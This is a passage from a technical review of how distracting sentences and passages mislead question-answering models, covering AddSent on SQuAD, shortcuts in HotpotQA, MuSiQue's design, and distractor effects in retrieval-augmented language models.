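If readers match keywords, an added sentence should work best when it contains the particular words on which a reader relies. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested this with attribution, a way of dividing responsibility for a model's output among the parts of its input. They used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an empty question, with the paragraph in place, and gradually blends in the real question while tracking how each part changes the probability of the reader's answer:

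IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

x stands for the vectors of the real question and x′ for those of the empty one. F is the probability of the answer, and α runs from 0 (the empty question) to 1 (the real one). The derivative gives the effect of a small change in part i at each value of α, and the integral adds up these effects. The attributions of all parts sum to the difference in the answer's probability between the real question and the empty one, so a word with an attribution near zero contributed almost nothing.

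They applied the method to the reader from *QANet* (2018), which scored 84.6% F1 on SQuAD. One question asks whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV. "Super" had low attribution, and adding a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" fooled the reader. Another question asks where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. "Australia" had high attribution, and adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand had no effect. The reader changed its answer when the researchers put "Australia" back into that sentence, although they had also moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph.

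Mudrakarta and colleagues then analysed 1,000 pairs, each made up of an AddSent sentence and a question the reader had originally answered correctly. The added sentence fooled the reader in 508 cases. It failed to do so 63% of the time when it lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution, and 40% of the time otherwise.

The difference is real but modest. These percentages imply that about 400 of the sentences lacked an important word. Predicting that those would fail and the rest would succeed is correct in about 61% of cases, compared with 51% for always predicting success. Therefore, either keyword matching is only part of the explanation, or attribution measures it imperfectly.

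### Later readers

BERT improved scores on these sentences considerably. The table's results for BERT-base (the smaller version of BERT) and RoBERTa-large (a larger successor trained on more text) come from *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020). That paper must have swapped RoBERTa's exact match and F1 scores, since exact match can't exceed F1, so the table gives the higher figures as F1.

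| | Original paragraph | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base | 88.5 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | – | 72.3 | 79.3 |
| Humans | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

BERT-base scored 19.7 points higher than BiDAF on AddSent, but it was already 13.0 points better on ordinary paragraphs. The added sentence still lowered BERT-base's score by 34.5 points, compared with 41.2 for BiDAF. In *QAInfomax* (2019), another BERT-base reader did slightly worse, with 51.0 on AddSent and 63.4 on AddOneSent. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), a BERT reader with extra training had the best scores of those compared. The paper attributes these scores largely to the reader's higher accuracy on normal SQuAD, not to any special resistance to distractors.

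Larger models did narrow the gap. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) compared two sizes of ELECTRA, another pre-trained transformer. With AddSent, exact match fell from 78.2% to 54.0% for the 14-million-parameter version and from 85.5% to 68.9% for the 110-million-parameter version.

Some published scores understate the problem because they average over altered and unaltered paragraphs. Chen and Tanrikulu's small ELECTRA model scored 62.7% exact match on the whole AddOneSent file, but 45.3% on the 728 items with a distracting sentence and 74.7% on the rest.

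Newly written sentences can also be harder for models than the original ones. Marcus (2024), in *Power in Numbers*, had GPT-3.5 write sentences in the style of AddSent for 8,992 SQuAD questions, and a small ELECTRA reader fell from 83.9% to 29.2% F1. Marcus checked 100 errors and traced 96 to the added sentence. In 29 of those 96, the sentence had kept some of the question's nouns, and some of these sentences assert a false answer to the question. For example, one question asks what committees in the Scottish Parliament are like compared to other systems, and the added sentence compares them to elephants. This report classes such sentences as counterfactual, not as distractors, so the fall to 29.2% overstates the effect of distractors.

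*How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on AddSentDiverse, a variant from *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), which used it mainly to retrain models. AddSentDiverse inserts different sentences from the original attacks, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table. The prompts for the GPT models included three solved examples, whereas the other models had been trained on SQuAD.

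| Reader | F1 without the sentence | F1 with the sentence | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.1 | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| DeBERTa | 93.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| LUKE | 95.2 | 57.5 | 37.7 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 85.4 | 65.9 | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 89.6 | 68.0 | 21.6 |

The GPT models' scores fell much less than those of the readers trained on SQuAD, although DeBERTa and LUKE did better on ordinary paragraphs. The training data may be part of the reason. Chen and Tanrikulu point out that crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at the paragraph, so a question often rewords the sentence that answers it. A reader trained on many such questions learns to look for similar wording, while a model shown three examples is less likely to learn this. GPT-3.5 may also have learned some of the answers during its own training.

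A loss of about 20 points is still large. More recent tests use other kinds of distractor. GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points when *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added four fake paragraphs, and *Sieve and Sage* (2026) found that distracting documents consistently lowered a language model's accuracy. Nobody seems to have published scores for today's leading models on the original AddSent sentences. Those sentences have been public since 2017, so a high score now could partly reflect memorization.

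### Type, wording and artificial text

Adding only one sentence largely rules out length as an explanation for the errors. Jia and Liang did not test a neutral sentence of the same length, but the 96.6% figure makes that control less necessary, because extra length alone would not lead models to take nearly all their wrong answers from the last sentence.

The effect of the fake answer's type is harder to judge, because AddSent always pairs a fake answer of the same type as the correct one with a sentence full of the question's words. The evidence from question length, AddAny and attribution all concerns the words. Measuring the effect of type would require keeping "The NBC division of ... handles foreign television distribution" and filling the gap with "Central Park" in one version and a different type of answer, such as a date, in another. The experiment on sixteen models did not include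 this comparison.

Some of Marcus's examples suggest that the wrong answer does not always have to match the correct one closely in type. One question asks what Rudyard Kipling was an influential spokesman for, and the answer is "imperialism". After the sentence "Robert Frost was an influential spokesman for oranges" was added, the model answered "oranges". A person could speak up for either, but oranges are not a plausible alternative to a political cause, so the similar wording seems to have been enough to mislead the model.

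The inserted sentences are also artificial. They always come last and reuse the same fake answers, and a BiDAF reader that Jia and Liang retrained on them apparently learned to exploit both patterns. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) object that constructed changes like these may not occur in practice. They replaced passages with versions from Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the answer. Across 16 readers of the BERT family, F1 fell by at most 1% on SQuAD and by at most about 3% on the answerable questions in its successor, SQuAD 2.0.

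But a typical Wikipedia edit doesn't add a rival answer in a sentence worded like the question. Wu and colleagues found that the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of cases where an edit caused an error, compared with 71.5% of cases where it didn't. Many of the errors therefore involved changes to the evidence itself, which AddSent leaves alone. The small losses show that models cope with ordinary editing, but they don't show that models cope with distractors.

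Unedited passages can also contain plausible wrong answers. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which teams wrote questions to fool a question-answering model but could not alter the passages. The model was good at finding answers of the right type, even when the passage did not contain the answer. Given a passage about the Texas colonist Stephen Austin and asked who won a Golden Globe for best actor in 1997, it answered "Stephen Austin".

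The team exploited this by asking about a less prominent person or thing when the passage mentioned others of the same type. One passage described "wide belts" of dust around stars, with radii over 50 astronomical units, and "narrow belts", with radii of 20 to 30 units and "relatively sharp boundaries". When asked to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 units and relatively sharp boundaries, the reader chose "narrow belts". With this and other tactics, such as confusing grammar, the team fooled the reader on 62% of its questions, counted before the organisers checked them. Kovatchev and colleagues did not separately measure the effect of mentioning others of the same type, but their impression was that a "who" question is harder when the passage names ten people than when it names one.

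## Checking whether a benchmark's distractors are hard enough

If a benchmark's passages usually contain only one candidate answer of the right type, a reader can score well by choosing whatever matches that type, then fail when a passage contains more than one. Some researchers have checked for this problem by testing readers that lack the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Others have replaced the benchmark's distractors with harder ones.

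Much of this work concerns *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 112,779 questions. Crowdworkers read the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and wrote a question that required both. Most are bridge questions, in which one article leads to the other through a link. The rest compare two similar things, such as the birth dates of two writers.

In HotpotQA's distractor setting, the reader receives two gold paragraphs and eight others, shuffled together. To choose the eight, Yang and colleagues used the question as a search query and took the Wikipedia paragraphs whose wording matched it best, giving rare words more weight. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, point out that the crowdworkers never saw these eight paragraphs, so a reader may not need both gold ones to answer the question.

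### A question that its answer type gives away

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The first gold paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and the second gives the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) print all ten paragraphs in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. The search that chose the distractors matched the French words in the question, so all eight are about places, mostly nature reserves and small Caribbean islands. Only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal. A reader can therefore find "pygmy chimpanzee" by looking for an animal's former name, without knowing what the reserve protects.

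Suppose we replace one of the island paragraphs with one about the okapi, another animal of the Congolese rainforest, which Europeans once called the African unicorn. The text now contains two former names of animals, so the shortcut no longer works and the reader needs the paragraph about the reserve to choose between them. The question and the gold paragraphs have not changed.

### Readers that see one paragraph at a time

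Min and colleagues built a reader that can't combine information from different paragraphs. It uses BERT to process the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, producing an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score.

This reader scored 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time, which could read the paragraphs together, scored 69.8 on a separate test set. The result is more surprising because Yang and colleagues had set aside the questions that a 2018 reader answered with high confidence and reserved the hardest ones for testing. The leading systems' scores were therefore not evidence that they combined paragraphs, though they may have done so.

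Min and colleagues then cut each question to five tokens, starting from the question word. Their reader still scored 52.1 F1 on the shortened questions. For example, a question about the government position of the woman who played a certain film role becomes "What government position was held". Those five words are enough, since only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position.

People can use the same shortcut. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions when given all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without seeing the gold paragraph that leads to the answer.

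To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 required both gold paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, mostly because they contained no wrong answer of the right type. Harder distractors could fix those 35, but not another 34 that a reader could answer from one paragraph regardless of the others. One of these asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so a reader doesn't need the rest of the description. The remaining four questions had faulty answers. Jiang and Bansal checked a separate sample of 50 bridge questions and found a shortcut in 26.

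Chen and Durrett tested a model that scores each sentence separately. It had to pick a sentence containing the answer, which is easier than giving the answer itself.

| Dataset | Random choice | Reader that scores sentences separately |
|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | 6.5% | 66.1% |
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 57.2% |
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 88.0% |

The reader did better on WikiHop than on HotpotQA, perhaps because WikiHop's wrong candidates are only loosely matched by type. The sentences also contain clues other than type. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. A single sentence describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, so it matches the question's wording as well as the type of answer it asks for.

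Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine entities, chosen at random from the paragraphs, as wrong options for each question. A model that saw only the question and the ten options was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for a version of BiDAF++ that also read the paragraphs. Adding more random options lowered all the models' scores, but the model without the paragraphs still did about as well as the others.

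### Replacing the distractors

Min and colleagues next tried to repair HotpotQA automatically. For each question, they retrieved 50 paragraphs and kept the eight that their reader judged most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. In a second version, they considered only paragraphs about the same type of entity as the gold paragraphs, such as a person. The table gives the reader's F1 before and after retraining on distractors selected in the same way.

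| Distractors in the test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| Selected to mislead the reader | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Selected to mislead the reader, with matching type | 40.7 | 58.4 |

The new distractors lowered the original reader's score of 67.1 by 20.3 points, so that score had depended heavily on the distractors being weak. Matching the distractors' type lowered the score by another 6.1 points, but this drop probably doesn't measure the effect of type alone. The reader scores each paragraph separately, so narrowing a fixed list of 50 by type can't produce a stronger distractor than the list already contained. The type-matched paragraphs probably came from a longer list, in which case more than the type changed.

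Retraining recovered most of the drop in score. The retrained reader was still given only one paragraph at a time, so it must have found clues that didn't require combining paragraphs. It may have learned to avoid whatever had attracted the first reader, since Min and colleagues had selected distractors that attracted that reader. Its lower score on the original distractors fits this explanation. Distractors that mislead one reader may therefore still contain shortcuts that another reader can learn.

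Adding many more ordinary distractors didn't remove the shortcuts either. Min and colleagues mixed the gold paragraphs with 500 retrieved ones, and their reader, after extra training on retrieved paragraphs, still scored 53.1 F1.

Jiang and Bansal wrote new distractors instead of searching for them. Their method, AddDoc, starts from the gold document that contains the answer. One question depends on where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer, Tata Consultancy Services, has its headquarters. The answer is Mumbai, and none of the original distractors mentions a headquarters. AddDoc copies the document about the company and makes two changes:

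1. It replaces the answer with a similar word, so "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi".
2. It replaces the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, "Valencia Street Circuit".

In the altered copy, a company called Valencia Street Circuit has its headquarters in Delhi. Warrier didn't work there, so Mumbai is still the only correct answer. AddDoc also adds a real document with the borrowed title, because a model could otherwise learn to ignore any title that appears only once. Each added document replaces one of the original distractors, so the number of documents stays the same.

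When Jiang and Bansal included four fake documents for each gold document containing the answer, exact match for a reader similar to BiDAF fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. In 96.3% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the new answer overlapped a fake document. They checked 50 examples and found no fake document that contradicted the correct answer. Retraining the reader on such documents raised its score on them to 37.7%, but 95.4% of the new errors still overlapped a fake document.

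The test reveals a serious weakness but doesn't isolate its cause, because each fake document both contains a wrong answer of the right type and repeats nearly all of the gold document's wording. The SQuAD attacks also combined these two features.

### How MuSiQue chose its questions and distractors

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to prevent shortcuts while building a dataset instead of repairing them afterwards. They made 24,814 multi-hop questions, each by joining two to four simple questions from existing datasets. For example, "Who succeeded the first president of Namibia?" joins a question about who that president was (Sam Nujoma) to one about who succeeded Sam Nujoma (Hifikepunye Pohamba).

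Before joining two questions, they hid the first answer in the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ...?" They gave this incomplete question to a trained reader model, along with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the model could still find the answer, Pohamba, it didn't need the first question, so they rejected the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test.

They then added distractors until each question had 20 paragraphs. To find them, they searched using the simple questions without the intermediate answers. A query containing "Sam Nujoma" would probably return more paragraphs about him, whereas a query without his name can also match paragraphs about other leaders and their successors. They searched only among paragraphs that were gold for some other simple question, so every distractor was the kind of paragraph that could contain an answer.

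To measure the effect of this choice, Trivedi and colleagues also built versions with distractors from all of Wikipedia. The table compares the F1 of a reader that answers from one paragraph with that of a reader given all the paragraphs.

| Source of distractors | Paragraphs | One-paragraph reader | Full reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Wikipedia | 10 | 42.5 | 57.2 |
| Gold paragraphs of other questions | 10 | 28.0 | 54.1 |
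| All of Wikipedia | 20 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| Gold paragraphs of other questions | 20 | 32.0 | 42.3 |

With ten paragraphs, the harder distractors lowered the one-paragraph reader's score by 14.5 points and the full reader's by only 3.1, so they mainly affected the reader that relied on the shortcut. With 20 paragraphs, the scores fell by 9.7 and 8.0 points, respectively. The final dataset uses 20 paragraphs and is harder overall, but it separates the two readers less well than the ten-paragraph version.

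The choice of distractor source also removed a less obvious flaw, which was that a model could pick out the gold paragraphs without seeing the question. Such a model scored 66.4 F1 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but zero when they were gold paragraphs from other questions. On HotpotQA it scored 67.6 F1, which means many of that benchmark's distractors can be recognised without the question.

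Rejecting weak questions mattered even more than choosing hard distractors. When Trivedi and colleagues kept the harder distractors but skipped the test with the hidden answer, the full reader scored 60.6, barely above the one-paragraph reader's 59.2. The comparison is imperfect because a model, not crowdworkers, worded the questions in that version.

On the finished MuSiQue dataset, the one-paragraph reader scored 32.0 F1, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA after training on the same number of questions. Trivedi and colleagues also used a measure from *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) that estimates how well a model can do without using one gold paragraph to select information from another. That score was 68.8 on HotpotQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue. People scored 78.0 F1 on MuSiQue and the best model scored 49.8, so the questions were hard for models but still answerable.

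### Repeating the test on language models

Language models may detect clues that earlier question-answering models missed. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* argues that AddDoc is too weak a test for language models because its fake documents have no link to the rest of the text. For example, nothing connects Valencia Street Circuit to Sachin Warrier.

The paper's own method creates pairs of fake paragraphs that together lead to a wrong answer. One question asks how many people the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games seats. The first fake paragraph places their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the second gives that arena's capacity as 4,500. To reject 4,500, a model must distinguish home games from playoff games. Such pairs lowered language models' F1 by up to 45% of its original value. The fake paragraphs were slightly shorter than the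 ones they replaced, so extra length can't explain the drop.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives an example of a language model relying on the type of answer expected. When asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in, the model correctly answered "Hancock County" from a paragraph that describes Greenfield as that county's seat. But it couldn't answer when asked where Dismore was born.

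To block this shortcut, Yun and colleagues added chains of false steps to MuSiQue questions, matching each wrong entity to the type of the right one. They also replaced the real answers with fictional ones so that models couldn't rely on memory. The added chains lowered exact match from 24.8% to 19.3% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and from 50.9% to 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main results list Gemini at 44.3% on the same test, so its loss may have been larger. They didn't compare the added chains with neutral text of the same length.

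The most thorough recent audit is in *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). They gave questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, then removed the evidence for one step at a time. If a model needs that step, its correct answer should become wrong. On average, 83% of correct answers on HotpotQA and 73% on MuSiQue stayed correct. Removing the same amount of background text left accuracy almost unchanged, so the evidence did matter for some questions.

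If a model's answer stays the same, it may come from memory, a shortcut or other evidence in the text. To separate these possibilities, Tao and colleagues rewrote MuSiQue questions and their evidence with fictional names and split some facts into two statements. They then added complete chains of facts that lead to rival answers. In their example, a man's son wrote a manuscript that is now in the Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote one that is in the West Museum. To answer a question about where the son's manuscript is, a model must keep track of who wrote which manuscript.

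They compared the versions on 73 questions. The table covers six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and the three current models named above. The last column shows how often the current models' correct answers stayed correct when evidence was removed.

| Version | Accuracy, older models | Accuracy, current models | Surviving answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 65.5% | 94.9% | 76.7% |
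| Fictional names | 58.8% | 93.0% | 42.1% |
| Fictional names and rival answers | 19.5% | 82.8% | 8.7% |

Using fictional names greatly reduced the number of answers that stayed correct when part of the evidence was missing, which suggests that the models had recalled many of them from memory. But 42.1% still stayed correct, even though the models could not have known these answers beforehand. The remaining text probably often contained only one suitable candidate. When it also contained rival candidates, few answers stayed correct.

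Adding rivals also showed that a good benchmark score can be misleading. GPT-4o answered 71.2% of the original questions correctly, but only 16.4% of those with fictional names and rivals. Current models lost about 10 points when rivals were added, compared with 39 for the older models. But on a larger set of 790 questions, 64% to 70% of the current models' wrong answers still exactly matched a planted rival.

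Tests like this have their own weaknesses. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that generated rivals may have a recognisable style, and a model could learn to avoid them because of it. *ChainCheck* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of whether a model can tell if the evidence is sufficient. A model can score almost perfectly on these tests and still be sensitive to how they were built. Tao and colleagues note that their fictional names and planned chains don't represent the full range of questions people ask.

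Distractors seem to mislead current models most when part of the evidence is missing. On HotpotQA questions with the fake paragraphs from *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, the three current models averaged 87.8% accuracy when all the evidence was present, which suggests that they can usually reject the fake paragraphs in that case. Removing one piece of evidence lowered their accuracy to 44.8%. On a sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions, the same removal lowered accuracy only from 81.2% to 69.7%, though the samples differ.

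In everyday use, the harm from distractors depends on how often a search misses the evidence and returns a convincing distractor instead. An audit can't measure how often this happens, because its designers decide which evidence to remove and which distractors to add.

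## Passages that a search engine returns by mistake

When a system answers from retrieved passages, its own search supplies distractors. In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, each about 100 words long, for the answers to real Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset. They searched with BM25, which matches words, and with Contriever, which compares vectors. For 33% of the questions with BM25, and 39% with Contriever, none of the ten highest-ranked passages contained the answer.

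A vector retriever like Contriever gives a high score to passages on topics similar to the question's, but such passages can still lack the answer. A better retriever makes fewer mistakes, but the wrong passages it does return look more like answers. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, and lists each retriever's five highest-ranked passages that lack the reference answer. With e5, a strong vector retriever, all five are about Nigeria's geography or climate. BM25's five include passages on the Gulf Stream, the British climate and how to state the direction of a wind. Passages picked at random cover subjects such as an Irish church and chess titles.

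### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues devised a way to score individual passages. They give a language model a question and one irrelevant passage, and instruct it to answer from the passage or else reply "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect (DE) of the passage is the probability that the model does not give this reply:

DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

In practice, the distracting effect (DE) is one minus the probability that the model gives to the first token of a reply declining to answer. If that probability is 0.05, the DE is 0.95 and the model would almost certainly attempt an answer. The model doesn't have to generate any text, so measuring many passages takes little compute.

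DE measures only whether a model would attempt an answer, not whether that answer would be wrong or come from the passage. A model that learned the answer in training might give it despite the instruction to abstain, and a harmless passage would then get a high score. Amiraz and colleagues respond that this affects all passages for a question similarly, so they use DE to rank passages for the same question. But they also call every passage above 0.8 a hard distractor and those below 0.2 weak ones, which compares scores across questions. For example, Falcon-3-3B, one of the smallest models they tested, often ignores the instruction to abstain, so most passages get high scores with it.

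Amiraz and colleagues collected distractors for 4,700 questions from four datasets. They ran an ordinary vector search, with and without a reranker, and a modified search that subtracted the correct answer's vector from the question's to find passages that were on the right topic but far from the answer. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage: one on a related topic, one about a hypothetical situation with a different answer, one that denied a wrong answer, and one that offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer.

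Ordinary search with a reranker was the most effective method for finding distracting passages, matching or beating every other method for about 52% of the questions. The average distracting effect (DE) of irrelevant passages was highest at the top of the ranking and decreased down the list. Adding the reranker raised the average among the top five. Amiraz and colleagues reason that an irrelevant passage reaches the top by misleading the retriever, and that one that also misleads the reranker is even more likely to mislead the language model.

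Distracting effect (DE) scores correlated strongly across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, so Amiraz and colleagues argue that DE is mostly a property of the passage and depends little on the model. However, the correlations compare only the order in which models rank the passages, and the scores themselves can differ widely. One passage scored 1.00 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

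### Adding one distractor to the gold passage

The prompts used to compute DE contain no evidence. To test whether DE also predicts errors when the evidence is present, Amiraz and colleagues gave each model the gold passage from Natural Questions together with one weak or hard distractor. They tried both orders and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Points lost with the hard distractor |
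|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |

A hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, while a weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4. Both kinds of prompt contained only one extra passage, so prompt length can explain little of the difference. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones in the same family, but even Llama-3.3-70B gave noticeably more wrong answers.

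One question asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again". According to the gold passage, Willie Nelson wrote it for the film *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude wrote two distractors. The first is about two other Nelson songs, and places "Always on My Mind" in *The Soldier* and "Blue Eyes Crying in the Rain" in *Brokeback Mountain*. The second says many people wrongly believe that "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B correctly answered *Honeysuckle Rose* when it was given the gold passage followed by the first distractor, but answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* when the second distractor followed instead.

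The passage with two wrong films did no harm, so a candidate of the right type does not seem to be enough to mislead the model. The harmful passage has only one wrong film but connects it to the song in the question, while also saying that the connection is false. This suggests that a wrong answer is more likely to mislead the model when the text links it to the subject of the question.

This is only one example, and the two passages differ in other ways too. The harmful passage counts as a hard distractor only for the three models with 3 billion parameters. The harmless passage has a DE of 0.34 for Falcon-3-3B, the model in the demonstration, and that is too high to count as weak. A stricter test would use a single passage and change only the name of the song.

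The averages give some further support, since passages on a related topic were the least distracting of the four kinds that Claude wrote. In the example of this kind, a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born is paired with his son's date of birth. The other three kinds usually attach a wrong answer to the subject of the question itself. This comparison is also imperfect, because a passage on a related topic may not contain a candidate answer of the right type.

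Real passages can contain the same kind of link. Another question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, which was in April 2005. The search returned a Wikipedia passage about a different dubbed version, which was on the channel from September 29, 2007. The passage has the right series and channel and a date, and only the word "first" in the question shows that the date is wrong. The passage had a DE of 1.0 for all seven models. Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even when its prompt also included the gold passage.

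### Related passages and random ones

Before DE existed, researchers compared passages returned by a search with passages drawn at random. In their 2024 study, Cuconasu and colleagues put the added passages first, then the gold passage, then the question. This table shows the percentage of correct answers with eight added passages.

| Model | Gold passage only | With 8 related passages | With 8 random passages |
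|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 56.4 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| MPT | 21.5 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Phi-2 | 44.4 | 34.2 | 42.6 |
| Falcon | 43.3 | 24.2 | 37.0 |

The related and random passages were all about 100 words long, so the prompts were about the same length, but accuracy was still 8 to 19 points lower with related passages. Cuconasu and colleagues then tried a retriever trained on hard negatives, and the irrelevant passages it returned lowered accuracy slightly more than Contriever's did. Adding one of them lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 40.7%, compared with 42.8% for one of Contriever's.

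Surprisingly, random passages sometimes helped, as they did for MPT in the table. They also helped in a test without a guaranteed gold passage, where Llama 2 received four retrieved passages. Adding 15 random ones raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a gain of about seven points, or the reported 35% in relative terms. Reddit posts and strings of random words helped as well. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that extra text might stop the model's attention from concentrating on too few tokens. They found that random documents roughly tripled the entropy of the attention scores, a measure of how widely attention is spread, but they did not consider this a definitive answer.

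*The Powerless Noise* offers a simpler explanation: random text looked useful because it reduced formatting failures. The original experiment cut off each output after 15 tokens, asked for answers of at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if it found no answer. It also supplied everything as plain text, without the chat format that some of the models had been trained on. Llama 3 answered only 14.6% of questions correctly from the gold passage alone, but 68.7% with 12 random passages added. With the gold passage alone, most of its outputs were blanks followed by phrases such as "(extract max 5 tokens)".

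The researchers then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the instructions about length and "NO-RES". Five models answered 81% to 87% of questions correctly from the gold passage alone. Adding 14 random passages lowered their accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With differently worded instructions, Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points from the random passages and Llama 2 lost 5.0. A modest amount of random text seems to do little harm to such models, but there is no good reason to add it.

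Even in the original study, which drew attention to random text, such text could be very harmful, depending on the position of the passages. When the gold passage came first and eight random passages separated it from the question, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 31.1%.

*The Powerless Noise* tested its improved settings only with random passages. The strict output rules may also have caused some of the harm from related passages in the 2024 table. The later results on hard and weak distractors suggest that the passages themselves cause much of this harm, since those results come from newer models whose instructions asked for a concise answer but did not limit it to five tokens or mention "NO-RES".

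### How many passages to retrieve

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one contains the answer, but it also brings in more distractors. Jin and colleagues tested this trade-off on Natural Questions with four language models and two retrievers, e5 and BM25. As they added passages from e5, accuracy first rose, then levelled off or dropped sharply. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell slightly. Yet e5 found relevant passages for more questions. Its first 40 passages included a relevant one for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25.

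These results could mean that e5 finds the answer early and has less to gain from a longer list. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every prompt contained one gold passage. They added equal numbers of irrelevant passages from e5, Contriever, BM25 or a random draw, and shuffled them. Accuracy generally fell as the number grew, and it fell furthest with passages from the stronger retrievers. On Natural Questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but not retrieved ones. A test of long prompts that uses only random filler can therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be with a real search engine.

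*LongRAG* (2024) describes a similar pattern with much longer lists. Retrieving 200 short passages included the answer 91% of the time, but the final answers became much worse, which the paper attributes to hard negatives. When the system instead retrieved up to eight much longer units of text, accuracy rose or stayed level. Something besides the total amount of text evidently matters, although longer units also give the model more context around each fact.

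### The position of the gold passage

A model may also fail because it overlooks the gold passage. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) moved the gold passage to different positions among the retrieved passages. The table shows accuracy for the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer input limit.

| Passages in the prompt | Gold passage first | Gold passage near the middle | Gold passage last |
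|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

The same model scored 88.6% with the gold passage alone and 56.0% with no passages. When the gold passage was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, the model did worse than with none. Tripling the number of passages made little difference when the gold passage was first or last.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with random passages in place of retrieved ones. Accuracy was higher, but the models still did worse when the passage with the answer was in the middle. Random passages rarely contain a plausible wrong answer to the question, so such answers are only part of the problem in this experiment.

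The favoured position varies by model. The smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the prompt. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly favoured text near the end. In long inputs, they often did better when the evidence was in the middle than when it was at the start.

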